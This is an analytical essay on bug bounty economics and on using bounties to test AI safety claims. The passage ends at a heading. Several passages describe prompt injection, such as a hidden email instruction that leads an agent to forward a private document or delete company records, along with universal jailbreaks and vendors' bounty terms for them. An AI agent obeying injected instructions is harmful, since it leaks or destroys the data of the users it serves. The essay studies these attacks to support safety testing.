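Most bounties receive a burst of reports within weeks of launch, then fewer and fewer. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, measured this in 35 public HackerOne programmes, using data up to February 2016. On average, the rate of discoveries was proportional to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch, so it fell to about 40% of its earlier level by the time a programme was ten times as old.

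Later bugs in a programme paid more, but not enough to keep people searching there. The chance that a finder would reach a k-th bug in one programme fell as k^−1.85, while the total reward by that point grew as k^1.40. Their product, the expected payoff, fell as k^−0.45, so by the tenth bug it was about 35% of its value at the first. When Maillart and colleagues did the same calculation for each finder's bugs across all 35 programmes, the payoff grew slowly, as k^0.19. Finders can therefore expect to earn more by taking the easier bugs in one programme and then moving to another.

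This calculation is partly circular, because how often people reach a tenth bug depends partly on whether they want to continue. Finders who leave for other reasons therefore make a programme look more exhausted than it is. But Maillart and colleagues also found direct signs of competition between sponsors. In their simplest regression, each additional programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme.

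They also found that programmes with twice as many finders received slightly more than twice as many bugs. They think this is because each person brings different skills and habits and soon runs out of bugs that those skills can reveal. They advise sponsors to spend more on recruiting new finders than on keeping successful ones, and to direct attention to major software changes, perhaps by temporarily raising rewards. Google's results are consistent with this. Top-tier and high-merit bugs tapered off later in 2025, and Wang and colleagues suggest they may have become harder to find after so many were found in late 2024.

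### Bounties compared with hired staff

A sponsor could instead spend the same money on employees. Finifter and colleagues compared the costs for Chrome and Firefox and, according to the news site SecurityWeek, concluded that bounties could be from two to hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring expert researchers.

Part of the saving comes from not paying for searches that find nothing, whereas an employer pays employees for that time. A professional who estimated the odds correctly would insist on a reward large enough to cover the failures, as in the $33,000 example, and much of the saving would disappear. Bounties are cheapest when finders come across flaws by accident, enjoy the search or overestimate their chances. The saving may not be as large for work that few people do for fun.

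Outsiders also find different kinds of flaw from internal teams. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) found a significant difference between the two in more than 25,000 valid security reports on Chromium, 48% of them from outsiders, and about 6,000 on Firefox, 30% of them from outsiders. A sponsor that replaced its security staff with a bounty, or its bounty with more staff, would probably miss some flaws. The flaws outsiders reported also differed from the ones attackers exploited, and Atefi and colleagues advise sponsors to use rewards to steer finders towards the kinds that attackers exploit.

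### What finders say they want

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list everything that affected their decisions, asked 159 to rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. Money and the chance to learn came out as the greatest benefits, while reputation was among the least important.

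When choosing between programmes, finders paid most attention to scope, the written rules on what can earn a reward, partly because it affects their odds of finding a bug. Their main complaints were about communication, including slow replies and disputes over how serious a bug was. They also valued safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a system in good faith. In the entry condition, a sponsor that argues over every report lowers the chance of acceptance, and one that never replies adds hours of chasing to the cost. Fixing either problem might bring in as many reports as raising rewards would, for less money.

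Finders put money first even though the overall elasticity is so low. One explanation is that money decides whether people take part and which programme they choose, while skill and the supply of bugs limit how many they find. Most of the survey's 159 respondents also probably came from messages that Akgul and colleagues sent to finders with a recent public report. The survey would therefore miss people who looked at the terms and decided not to take part, who are the people a higher reward would have to persuade.

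### OpenAI's increase in November 2026

All of this evidence on pay predates AI tools that can find serious bugs with little help. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in December 2024 partly because of such tools. By July 2026, GitHub had restructured its bounty after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). If an AI tool cut the 40-hour search to four hours, a reward of $3,300 would be enough at the same odds, but the odds would change because other finders would have the tool too.

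OpenAI raised its maximum security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. In November 2026 it raised the rewards below that maximum, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The base reward for an exceptional one is still capped at $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

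OpenAI multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report, such as one that reliably demonstrates the flaw. It also pays larger bonuses to finders in the higher levels of its five-tier loyalty scheme, and sets aside extra money for short campaigns on new features. Finders who received a bounty in the 30 days before OpenAI announced the new reward ranges are paid the difference if they would have earned more under them. These payments can't increase the number of bugs found by work already done, but they may reassure people who would otherwise hold back a report in case rewards rise.

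The campaigns and the quality bonus fit the evidence well. The loyalty scheme is harder to justify if Maillart and colleagues are right that each finder soon runs out of new flaws to find in one programme. It might still stop a few very productive people from leaving. Quadrupling the rewards for medium flaws could be expensive if finders respond as weakly as they did at Google.

These rewards are for security flaws in OpenAI's software and services. Its separate bounty for safety problems, such as a model carrying out harmful actions at scale, initially paid up to $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. At the odds in the earlier example, a $7,500 reward would justify about nine hours of searching.

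### From bugs to claims

A large piece of software nearly always contains another bug, but a particular safety claim may be true, in which case no amount of skill will produce a valid refutation. If a finder thinks there is only a 5% chance that a claim is false, the chance of finding a flaw can't be higher than 5%. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, the reward would have to be at least $132,000. The better supported a claim is, the more a sponsor must offer to get anyone to test it. A sponsor could address this by putting many claims under the same bounty, so that a week spent learning how a model works gives the finder several chances to win. Developers also publish new claims with each model, so a sponsor could relaunch the bounty with each release and get the early burst of reports again.

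Google's experience suggests that a reward for refuting a claim would attract a few skilled people. That might be enough, since a sponsor needs only one good refutation. But Google could draw on professionals who already made a living from bounties, whereas few people make a living from refuting claims about AI. Many of the people who could refute these claims already have jobs at AI developers, universities or safety organisations. A high reward might persuade some machine-learning researchers to switch to safety research, or it might only draw people away from other safety research. A sponsor can't tell from the software studies which is more likely.

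Generative Red Team 2 shows that low rewards can work for flaws that people can find quickly. Its main reward of $500 would pay for less than seven hours of work at $75 an hour, even for someone certain to win. Nearly 500 people took part anyway, at a conference they may well have been attending for other reasons. A test that requires weeks of experiments would probably get far fewer volunteers.

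Such experiments also cost money. If the 40-hour search also needed $2,000 of computing time, its total cost would rise to $5,000 and the necessary reward to about $55,000. A sponsor could instead supply the computing time, which would reduce the reward to $33,000. On average this would save the sponsor nothing, because it would pay for about eleven searches for each success, and their computing time would cost $22,000, the same amount by which the reward fell. But finders would risk less of their own money, and a developer may be able to provide computing time more cheaply than they can buy it. The sponsor would have to screen applicants, because some would use the computing time for something else.

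Reputation may matter more here than it did to the people Akgul and colleagues surveyed. A researcher who refutes a well-known claim can publish the result, which may help them get a job or a grant. Maillart and colleagues make a similar point about software, where finding a rare or critical bug can make someone's career. Suppose a finder values a publication at $10,000 and could publish any genuine flaw, even if someone else reported it first or the judge rejected it. A 20% chance of finding one is then worth $2,000, so the reward has to cover only the remaining $1,000 of the original $3,000 cost, and about $11,000 would be enough. If the sponsor forbids publication, the necessary reward returns to $33,000.

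## Duplicate reports and machine-written reports

In the $33,000 example, the finder had a 65% chance of reporting a flaw first, which is roughly the rate in software. Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues (2021), in *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security*, put duplicates at 30 to 40% of bounty reports. They add that several people may spend weeks on the same bug, but only the first to report it is paid. They took the percentage from earlier research and give no dates for it, but it must predate the AI tools that now find bugs and write reports.

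### The race to be first

Suppose n people search independently for one flaw, all equally fast, and each has a chance q of finding it. The chance that nobody finds it is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Exactly one person is then first, and since all are equally fast, each person's chance of being that one is 1/n of the total. Dividing by q, a person's chance of finding the flaw at all, gives the chance that a successful finder is first:

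P(first) = [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] / (nq)

If each person independently has a 20% chance of finding a given flaw (q = 0.2), the expected share of reports that aren't duplicates is 81% with 3 people, 45% with 10 and 17% with 30. Five people would produce 33% duplicates and six 39%, so five or six competitors would be enough to explain the duplicate rate that Cuevas and colleagues give.

Finders need a larger reward to break even when more people search for the same flaw. With 30 people searching, the finder in the earlier example would need about $129,000. The sponsor gains little from the additional searchers. Ten people have an 89% chance of finding the flaw between them, and another 20 people raise this to 99.9% by spending 800 more hours.

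The formula is too optimistic if people search in the same way. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program for transferring data with many billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he attributes duplicates to several people running the same tools. In the extreme case, ten people run an identical tool with a 20% chance of finding the flaw, so either all of them find it or none do. Each successful finder then has only a 10% chance of being first, and the sponsor is no more likely to hear of the flaw than if one person had searched.

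Racing also makes reports worse. O'Hare and Shepherd (2020), in *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification*, describe finders who rush in a report that lacks essential details. While the sponsor is asking for these, someone else may send a fuller report of the same flaw and earn nothing. GitLab only partly solves this by paying a later finder who shows that a flaw is worse than it first seemed. The problem would be more serious for a safety claim, where good evidence takes longer to collect. If the developer's claim allows for two failures in 200 requests and a finder has seen four, the finder ought to test another thousand requests, but someone else may report first in the meantime.

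Finders could avoid this dilemma if they could prove when they found something. Anthropic already does this for the software flaws its models find by publishing a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the details. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. A finder could publish a hash on the day of the discovery and then spend a month on further tests. Some people would publish hashes of hundreds of guesses and reveal only the one that turned out to be right, so a sponsor would have to limit how many each person could register.

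### Splitting the reward

A sponsor could instead divide the reward equally among everyone who reports the flaw before a deadline. Average pay would stay the same, because the sponsor still pays one full reward whenever at least one person succeeds, and each of the n people still has an expected share of 1/n. With ten people, q = 0.2 and a reward of $33,000, a successful finder earns about $14,700 on average under either rule. If the sponsor pays only the first report, a successful finder has a 45% chance of receiving $33,000 and a 55% chance of receiving nothing. With a split, every successful finder receives at least $3,300 and can use all the time before the deadline to improve the evidence. Waiting for the deadline does less harm for most errors in a model card than for software flaws, which leave users exposed until they are fixed.

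Splitting the bounty rewards copying, because someone who hears about a flaw can reword the report and claim a share. It also rewards false identities. Two honest finders would get $16,500 each, but if one of them also reported under three invented names, that person would collect $26,400 and the other would get $6,600. Under the first-finder rule, the extra reports would earn nothing. A sponsor could check identities before paying, though this would exclude people who need to stay anonymous, such as the developer's own employees. The sponsor could also require logs of each finder's experiments. But someone can use an AI tool to quickly test another person's idea and produce genuine logs, so a judge would struggle to tell a copy from an independent discovery.

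### Paying for replication

A second set of genuine logs may still be worth buying when the finding is statistical, because the first report may be luck. In the earlier example of a true 1% claim, one of the 495 finders could easily see at least eight failures in 200 requests by chance, but a single repeat on fresh requests would do so only about 0.1% of the time. Another report of Micky's bug, by contrast, adds almost nothing once a judge has watched the demonstration open the calculator.

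A failed replication is harder to interpret. If the model's true failure rate is 4%, four times what the developer claimed, a second test of 200 requests has only a 55% chance of producing at least eight failures. A sponsor that required the same result twice would therefore reject almost half of the correct reports of this kind. It would do better to pay for a larger second sample. In 1,000 requests, a true rate of 4% would produce about 40 failures, compared with about 10 if the claim were true.

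A second report deserves payment as a replication if the first left real doubt and the second could have contradicted it. The second finder needs to draw new requests and preferably write new code, since reusing the first finder's prompts and scripts would repeat any mistakes in them. Someone who reports a test because of how it turned out provides weaker evidence than someone who committed to the test before running it.

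O'Hare and Shepherd propose that the sponsor pass each report to a group of vetted hackers, who try to reproduce it and get paid whether or not they succeed. A fixed fee is better than a share of the reward, which would give replicators a financial reason to confirm the flaw. O'Hare and Shepherd also warn that replicators could leak the finding, collude with the finder, or dismiss the report and then submit it themselves. A sponsor could reduce the risk of collusion by choosing replicators at random and hiding the finder's name.

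### Reports of flaws that don't exist

AI tools made it easy to report flaws that don't exist, and curl's developers were among the first to suffer from this. They had run a bounty through HackerOne since April 2019. According to CoClaw, which summarises Stenberg's posts, it had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000. But by July 2025 only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine, and each report typically occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours. If each person spent that long, the team spent 30 to 240 hours on every genuine vulnerability.

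In his slides, Stenberg describes one report in which the faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen and the debugging output was made up. According to LWN, a news site for open-source developers, he tried several ways to discourage such reports. He added a form asking people whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. People he banned could open new accounts the next day, though public shaming helped a little.

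Curl's bug bounty ended on 31 January 2026, as *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced. In their new policy, curl's developers blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives" to invent flaws (quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*).

Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, also later suspended payments because of illegitimate AI-generated reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. Google paused its open-source bug bounty in October for the same reason. It said the "vast majority" of the automated submissions were not valid, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google has promised an update in early 2027.

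GitHub kept its bounty open but restructured it to reduce what it called noise. On 27 July 2026 it cut public rewards by at least half at every severity level. The reward for a critical flaw fell from $20,000–$30,000 or more to a fixed $10,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). GitHub moved the higher rewards to an invitation-only programme.

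### Real flaws that arrive too fast

At curl, the invented reports largely stopped within a few months, but the number of reports did not fall. In March 2026 the developers returned to HackerOne, still without paying rewards. The volume then doubled again, and the share of reports describing a real vulnerability recovered to about 15 or 16%, according to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of one of Stenberg's posts. By May the team was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, quoted in Willison 2026). In October it received about ten a day for several days in a row (Stenberg's weekly update, 24 October 2026).

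The return of the reports suggests that people did not send them mainly for money. It is harder to tell whether ending the bounty improved their quality, because AI models were improving quickly over the same months.

Better reports also take longer to handle. A developer can reject a report about a nonexistent function in minutes, but Stenberg estimates that a plausible one takes hours or days. If ten reports a day each took four hours, they would occupy five people full time before anyone had fixed anything. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg objects to the word "slop" because the reports are typically accurate, and argues that ignoring them would betray curl's users by leaving real vulnerabilities unfixed.

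Many of these reports describe a real problem but misclassify it. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email in November 2026. The developers confirmed five, classed 36 as bugs with no effect on security, and dismissed the other four. A bounty on safety claims would probably attract many similar reports, describing real misbehaviour that doesn't contradict any claim.

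Even confirmed flaws can accumulate unfixed. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws in important software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 37,966 findings up to 2 November, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 as fixed. It calls this "a staggering failure".

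The comparison is unfair because the larger number is a count of candidates, most of which nobody had yet checked or reported. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) says the company had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, the people who look after the software, and that they had patched 629. This is about 12% of the reported flaws, or 4% on VulnCheck's count of fixes. Some of the reports were recent, so the share will probably rise, but on either count maintainers had not fixed most of the flaws they knew about. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also concludes that part of VulnCheck's criticism holds and part rests on a misreading.

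Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 6,009 (94%) as real. The confirmed findings include flaws that someone had already reported or that a maintainer was unlikely to fix, so fewer than 94% were useful.

About 1,650 of the ledger's 7,349 entries, more than a fifth, are duplicates. Anthropic uses that label for a flaw that matches another of its own findings, so its models had mostly been finding the same flaws more than once. VulnCheck instead took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. That does happen too. In an earlier post, VulnCheck described a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that the company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

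Even accurate reports have led some sponsors to stop paying. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software, paused in March 2026. HackerOne, which runs it, said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The programming platform Node.js lost its rewards as a result.

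Sponsors of bounties on claims might escape part of this problem. A large program can contain hundreds of separate bugs, but a developer can correct a claim and close the bounty on it after the first valid refutation. The developer would still have to read the invalid reports. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, who has long paid small rewards to readers who find errors in his books, stopped accepting reports for a time in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, readers were using AI to generate reports faster than he could check them.

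### Filters and the people they exclude

The most direct way to discourage worthless reports is a deposit that the sponsor returns only if the report is valid. Suppose a report costs c to produce, a valid one earns R, and the deposit is d. Sending a report is profitable on average when its chance of being valid is above

p = (c + d) / (R + d).

If the reward is $5,000 and a report costs $1 to generate, someone without scruples gains on average by sending any report with a better than 1 in 5,000 chance of acceptance. A $260 deposit, forfeited if the report is rejected, raises that threshold to about 5%. An honest finder whose reports have a 70% chance of acceptance would lose an average of $78 per report in deposits, which is tolerable. But the deposit has to grow with the reward, and keeping the same threshold for the $250,000 that Micky earned would require a deposit of about $13,000.

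Few students or people in poor countries could afford a deposit that large. Deposits would also discourage anyone who distrusts the judge, a serious drawback when the judge works for the company whose claim is in dispute. A sponsor that kept the deposits would make money by rejecting reports, so an independent body should hold them. Returning the deposit for any honest attempt, valid or not, would be fairer to finders, but someone would have to judge their honesty.

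Reputation can do a similar job without money. HackerOne lets sponsors restrict reports from people with a poor ratio of valid to invalid ones. GitHub adopted this in July and lets newcomers send up to four reports while they build a record (GitHub, 2026). Unless the platform checks identities, anyone can get around such a limit by opening more accounts, as curl's developers found with their bans. The limit also falls hardest on newcomers, and almost everyone would be new to a bounty on AI claims. The most successful participant in Generative Red Team 2 began with single jailbreaks that the judges rejected. Under a four-report limit, he might have run out of attempts before he learnt what they wanted.

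Invitation-only programmes exclude far more people. To join GitHub's private programme, a finder must first have reported one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity flaws. Members earn $20,000 for a high-severity flaw, compared with $5,000 in the public programme, and get faster replies. Restricting entry this way fits the evidence that a few skilled people find most of the valuable bugs. For a safety claim, however, an invitation-only bounty would let the developer choose its own critics, and would lose much of its advantage over a hired red team. An outside body could choose the members instead.

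Sponsors increasingly ask for evidence that they can run. Google now prefers short reports with little more than a reproducer, which is code that triggers the bug, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Requiring reproducers is a better test than Nextcloud's demand for screenshots, which are easy to fake. It screens out invented flaws but not reports that exaggerate real ones, and AI tools can write reproducers too. Anthropic's scanner included reproducers with its 45 findings on curl, and the developers still decided that 40 were not vulnerabilities. Google demanded stronger proof for its open-source bounty in March, as CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported, but still paused product reports seven months later.

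For a claim about a failure rate, runnable evidence could be a script that draws fresh requests, sends them to the model and counts the failures. The judge could rerun it without relying on the finder's figures. But strictly requiring such evidence would exclude people who can't afford the computing time or have no access to the model. It would also exclude objections to an argument. The reviewers who found gaps in DeepMind's safety case, for example, had no code to demonstrate them.

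With automated triage, anyone could submit a report, and software would filter the reports before people read them. If 50 of 1,000 reports were valid, and the filter passed 95% of the valid reports and 10% of the rest, people would have to read about 143 reports, a third of them valid. The filter would wrongly discard two or three valid reports. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others have contributed to a $12.5 million fund for tools that help open-source maintainers process reports, according to a summary by daily.dev.

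The two or three discarded reports may be the most unusual ones, since a filter trained on past reports will do worst on flaws unlike any in those reports. If the filter is an AI model and the reports concern that model or a closely related one, it may also reject reports of harmful answers that it fails to recognise as harmful. A sponsor could use another company's model for triage and have people read a random sample of the rejected reports. If 5 of 100 sampled rejections were valid, the sponsor would know that the filter was losing far more than two or three in a thousand.

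## Disputes over what is in scope

A finder can be the first to report a real flaw, supply a script that reproduces it, and still earn nothing because it is out of scope, meaning the sponsor's written rules don't cover it. A software sponsor can mostly set its scope by listing products and types of attack, but an AI developer also has to separate a model's faults from its ordinary behaviour, which is harder to put in writing.

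Suppose an AI agent that manages someone's email reads a message containing a hidden instruction and forwards a private document to a stranger. The person who discovers this reports it as a leak. The bounty's sponsor might reply that agents sometimes obey stray instructions and users should expect it, that a different team handles abuse, or that its engineers tried the attack ten times without success. Any of these replies could be sincere, including the last, since an attack that works 20% of the time has about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row.

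A similar disagreement arose in June 2026, when a researcher shared what appeared to be harmful outputs from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic also said that getting past the model's refusals did not switch off its other safeguards. Even if Anthropic was right, the model may still have answered requests it was meant to refuse. Whether that deserves a reward depends on what the sponsor offered to pay for.

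### The terms of four programmes

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for problems that could cause harm but aren't security vulnerabilities. The program pays for reports of harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, leaks of its proprietary information, and ways to bypass its account controls, such as bans (OpenAI, 2026). A prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an agent reads and obeys, must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. For other harmful actions by agents, the finder has to show only "plausible and material harm".

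OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, such as those that only produce rude language or information anyone could easily find with a search engine. OpenAI may still pay for an unlisted flaw, case by case, if it leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward as $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible problems reported with recommended fixes. OpenAI can also move a report between this programme and its security bounty, which could greatly change the finder's reward because the maximum base reward for a security flaw is $100,000.

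OpenAI handles the most dangerous jailbreaks in a private programme. In July 2026, it doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a whole set of test questions, in this case about biological risks. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anthropic's model safety bounty also focuses on universal jailbreaks. In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 and defined a jailbreak as "universal" if it gets the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. It asked people to email other safety concerns, with enough detail to replicate them, but mentioned no payment for these reports. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* raised the maximum to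 $25,000 in May 2025. By mid-2026 the maximum was $35,000, for jailbreaks that work on a fixed set of biological questions, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic has since opened a separate HackerOne programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5 that could help with cyberattacks.

Google started a dedicated bug bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025. The largest base reward is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Search, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Bonuses can raise the reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google also pays for attacks that leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters, the numbers that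 determine how it behaves.

Google excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues" from its bounties. A prompt injection can still earn a reward if it makes an agent alter someone's data, because Google pays for the damage to the victim rather than for the injection itself.

### What other vendors accept

These four programmes cover AI in unusual detail. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 AI vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 96 had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies placed some common kinds of flaw in or out of scope.

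| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a model by extracting its workings | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Only seven vendors mentioned hallucinations, so one more accepting them would have doubled the acceptance rate to 29%. But it is fairly clear that vendors generally accept flaws that resemble ordinary security failures and tend to exclude complaints about what a model says.

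Piao and colleagues examined 319 recorded incidents involving vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of incidents and misinformation 15%, compared with 11% for privacy breaches. The incidents come from a database that relies heavily on media reports, so it probably overstates the most visible harms, and many security attacks never become public. Even so, a vendor that pays only for security flaws will learn little from its bounty about a large share of the harms people report.

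When vendors explained an exclusion, they most often said that the finder had shown too little impact (eight cases) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five cited poor reproducibility, four called the risk low and two said they could not patch the flaw. Some vendors avoid argument by treating their list of eligible issues as complete. Atlassian, a software company, excludes any AI issue that it hasn't explicitly mentioned. This makes the scope clear to finders, but it also means they can't earn a reward for a kind of flaw that Atlassian hasn't thought of.

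### Why sponsors keep scope narrow

OpenAI excluded model safety problems from its first bounty in 2023 because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Its 2026 safety programme is broader, but it still requires unlisted flaws to have a discrete fix.

Google objects on practical grounds. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) ask people to report harmful content through the product's feedback button because it records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is a good reason to use the button, but it doesn't explain why such reports should earn nothing, since Google could pay for reports sent that way.

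Piao and colleagues report that Google has also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This argument is persuasive when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing at them, but not when someone extracts help with a biological weapon, which puts other people at risk. OpenAI's and Anthropic's separate bounties for biological jailbreaks suggest that both companies accept this distinction.

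All three developers discount information that people can get elsewhere. Anthropic explains why in the most detail, in a draft jailbreak severity scale that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Quartz (2026) lists the scale's four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how broadly it adds it, how easily someone could turn the jailbreak into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Under this scale, a jailbreak that helps find a software flaw might be rated serious one month and trivial the next. SecurityBrief UK describes Anthropic's example, a flaw that would have been very valuable to an attacker before its public disclosure but that scanners and existing models can now find unaided.

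This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it makes the reward depend on events outside the finder's control. A finder could start work on a serious jailbreak and finish after another company has released a model that gives the same help to anyone who asks.

These arguments are weaker when the flaw is in a published claim. If a developer says its model refuses 99% of some kind of request and the true figure is 90%, the claim is wrong even if every answer is available in a library. The developer can also correct the figure without fixing the model, as with OLMo's model card.

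### Six rewards

The Effective Altruism Forum essay, published by early June 2026, criticises all these programmes as too narrow but is harshest about OpenAI's. Its author reports that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. But too few people may have known about the bounty, or OpenAI may have interpreted its rules strictly to save money. OpenAI publishes no record of what it rejects or why, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

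The essay's figures are hard to reconcile with other evidence. The essay dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it on 25 March 2026. A few days later, Quinn found that Bugcrowd, which hosts it, already showed two rewards averaging $500. If all six rewards came after the launch, they all fell within the three-month window. The first two would have totalled $1,000 and the other four at least $1,000 more, so the average could not have been below about $333.

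A private trial from July 2025 would explain both discrepancies. The two larger rewards could then date from early 2026, recent enough to count in March but too old to count by late May. This is a guess, because OpenAI did not mention a trial when it launched the programme.

The low average is not strong evidence against the programme, because most valid reports in any bounty describe minor flaws. Quinn found that payments in OpenAI's security bounty also averaged only $590.95 over three months, when the maximum was $100,000. The number of rewards is stronger evidence. Infosecurity Magazine counted 409 security rewards between April 2023 and March 2026, about 11 a month. Six safety rewards in the ten weeks after the launch would be fewer than three a month, at a stage when most bounties get a burst of reports. If the programme began in July 2025, the rate was even lower.

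The author also objects to the 50% reproducibility rule but describes it as applying to every safety report, when OpenAI applies it only to prompt injection. The essay quotes more flexible wording from the Bugcrowd rules, in which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the finder shows that the result was not a fluke. Someone with an injection that works 10% of the time and does serious damage could reasonably read these terms as either accepting or excluding it.

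### Rare but grave failures

A prompt injection that works 60% of the time and costs the victim $100 would meet a 50% success-rate threshold, with an average loss of $60 per attempt. Another injection against the same agent might work only 1% of the time but make the agent delete a company's records, at a cost of $1 million. It would miss the threshold, even though its average loss is $10,000 per attempt.

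An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts are independent, someone who sends the second injection to the same company in 69 emails has a 50% chance of deleting its records. That injection would therefore pass the 50% test if the sponsor counted the 69 emails as one attempt, although the danger is the same either way.

The threshold does save judges time. If an attack works half the time, a judge who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works 1% of the time, the judge needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance. That is about 50 hours of work if each attempt takes ten minutes by hand.

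A script could make those attempts unsupervised, so a sponsor could drop the threshold and ask the finder to state how often the attack works and what damage it does. The judge would check the stated rate, and the sponsor would then base the reward on both the rate and the damage.

Scripts won't help with the rarest failures. If an agent does something disastrous once in a million runs, a judge would need about three million runs to be fairly sure of seeing it. But the sponsor may have a log of the original event. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic said that its model had not produced some of the outputs, and a judge could use logs to settle a question like that without repeating the event.

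### Bounties on products and bounties on claims

The 50% rule shows how far these programmes are from testing claims. Suppose OpenAI published a claim that no prompt injection hijacks its agent in more than 1% of attempts, and a finder produced one that worked 5% of the time. That injection would refute the claim, but its success rate would be far below the 50% needed for a reward.

None of the four programmes offers money for showing that a published safety claim is false. Someone who found that a model card understated a failure rate could submit the error under OpenAI's rule on unlisted flaws. Correcting the number would be a discrete fix, but the finder would also have to show that the wrong number led directly to user harm, perhaps by finding a customer who had relied on it.

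They also don't offer anything for refuting an interpretability claim. OpenAI does pay people who get a model to reveal proprietary information about its reasoning, but this protects the company's secrets and doesn't test whether a description of how the model works is correct.

Bounties for universal jailbreaks come closest to bounties on safety claims. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes one that, in effect, tested the claim that Anthropic's safeguards were robust. It covered a prototype of a system that screens for dangerous scientific requests. Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months.

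However, the claim under test was much narrower than "the model won't help with weapons". A method that extracted detailed answers to nine of the ten questions would not have counted, though it would have alarmed anyone who believed the broader claim.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared seven AI developers. Only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had no bounty for flaws in their models. OpenAI had let safety researchers test models early but had announced no payments. It has since added safety and biological bounties, which are progress, but like jailbreak bounties they reward people for showing that a product does something it shouldn't. Generative Red Team 2 did pay for evidence against a model card, but it lasted only two days.

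### Making the rules predictable

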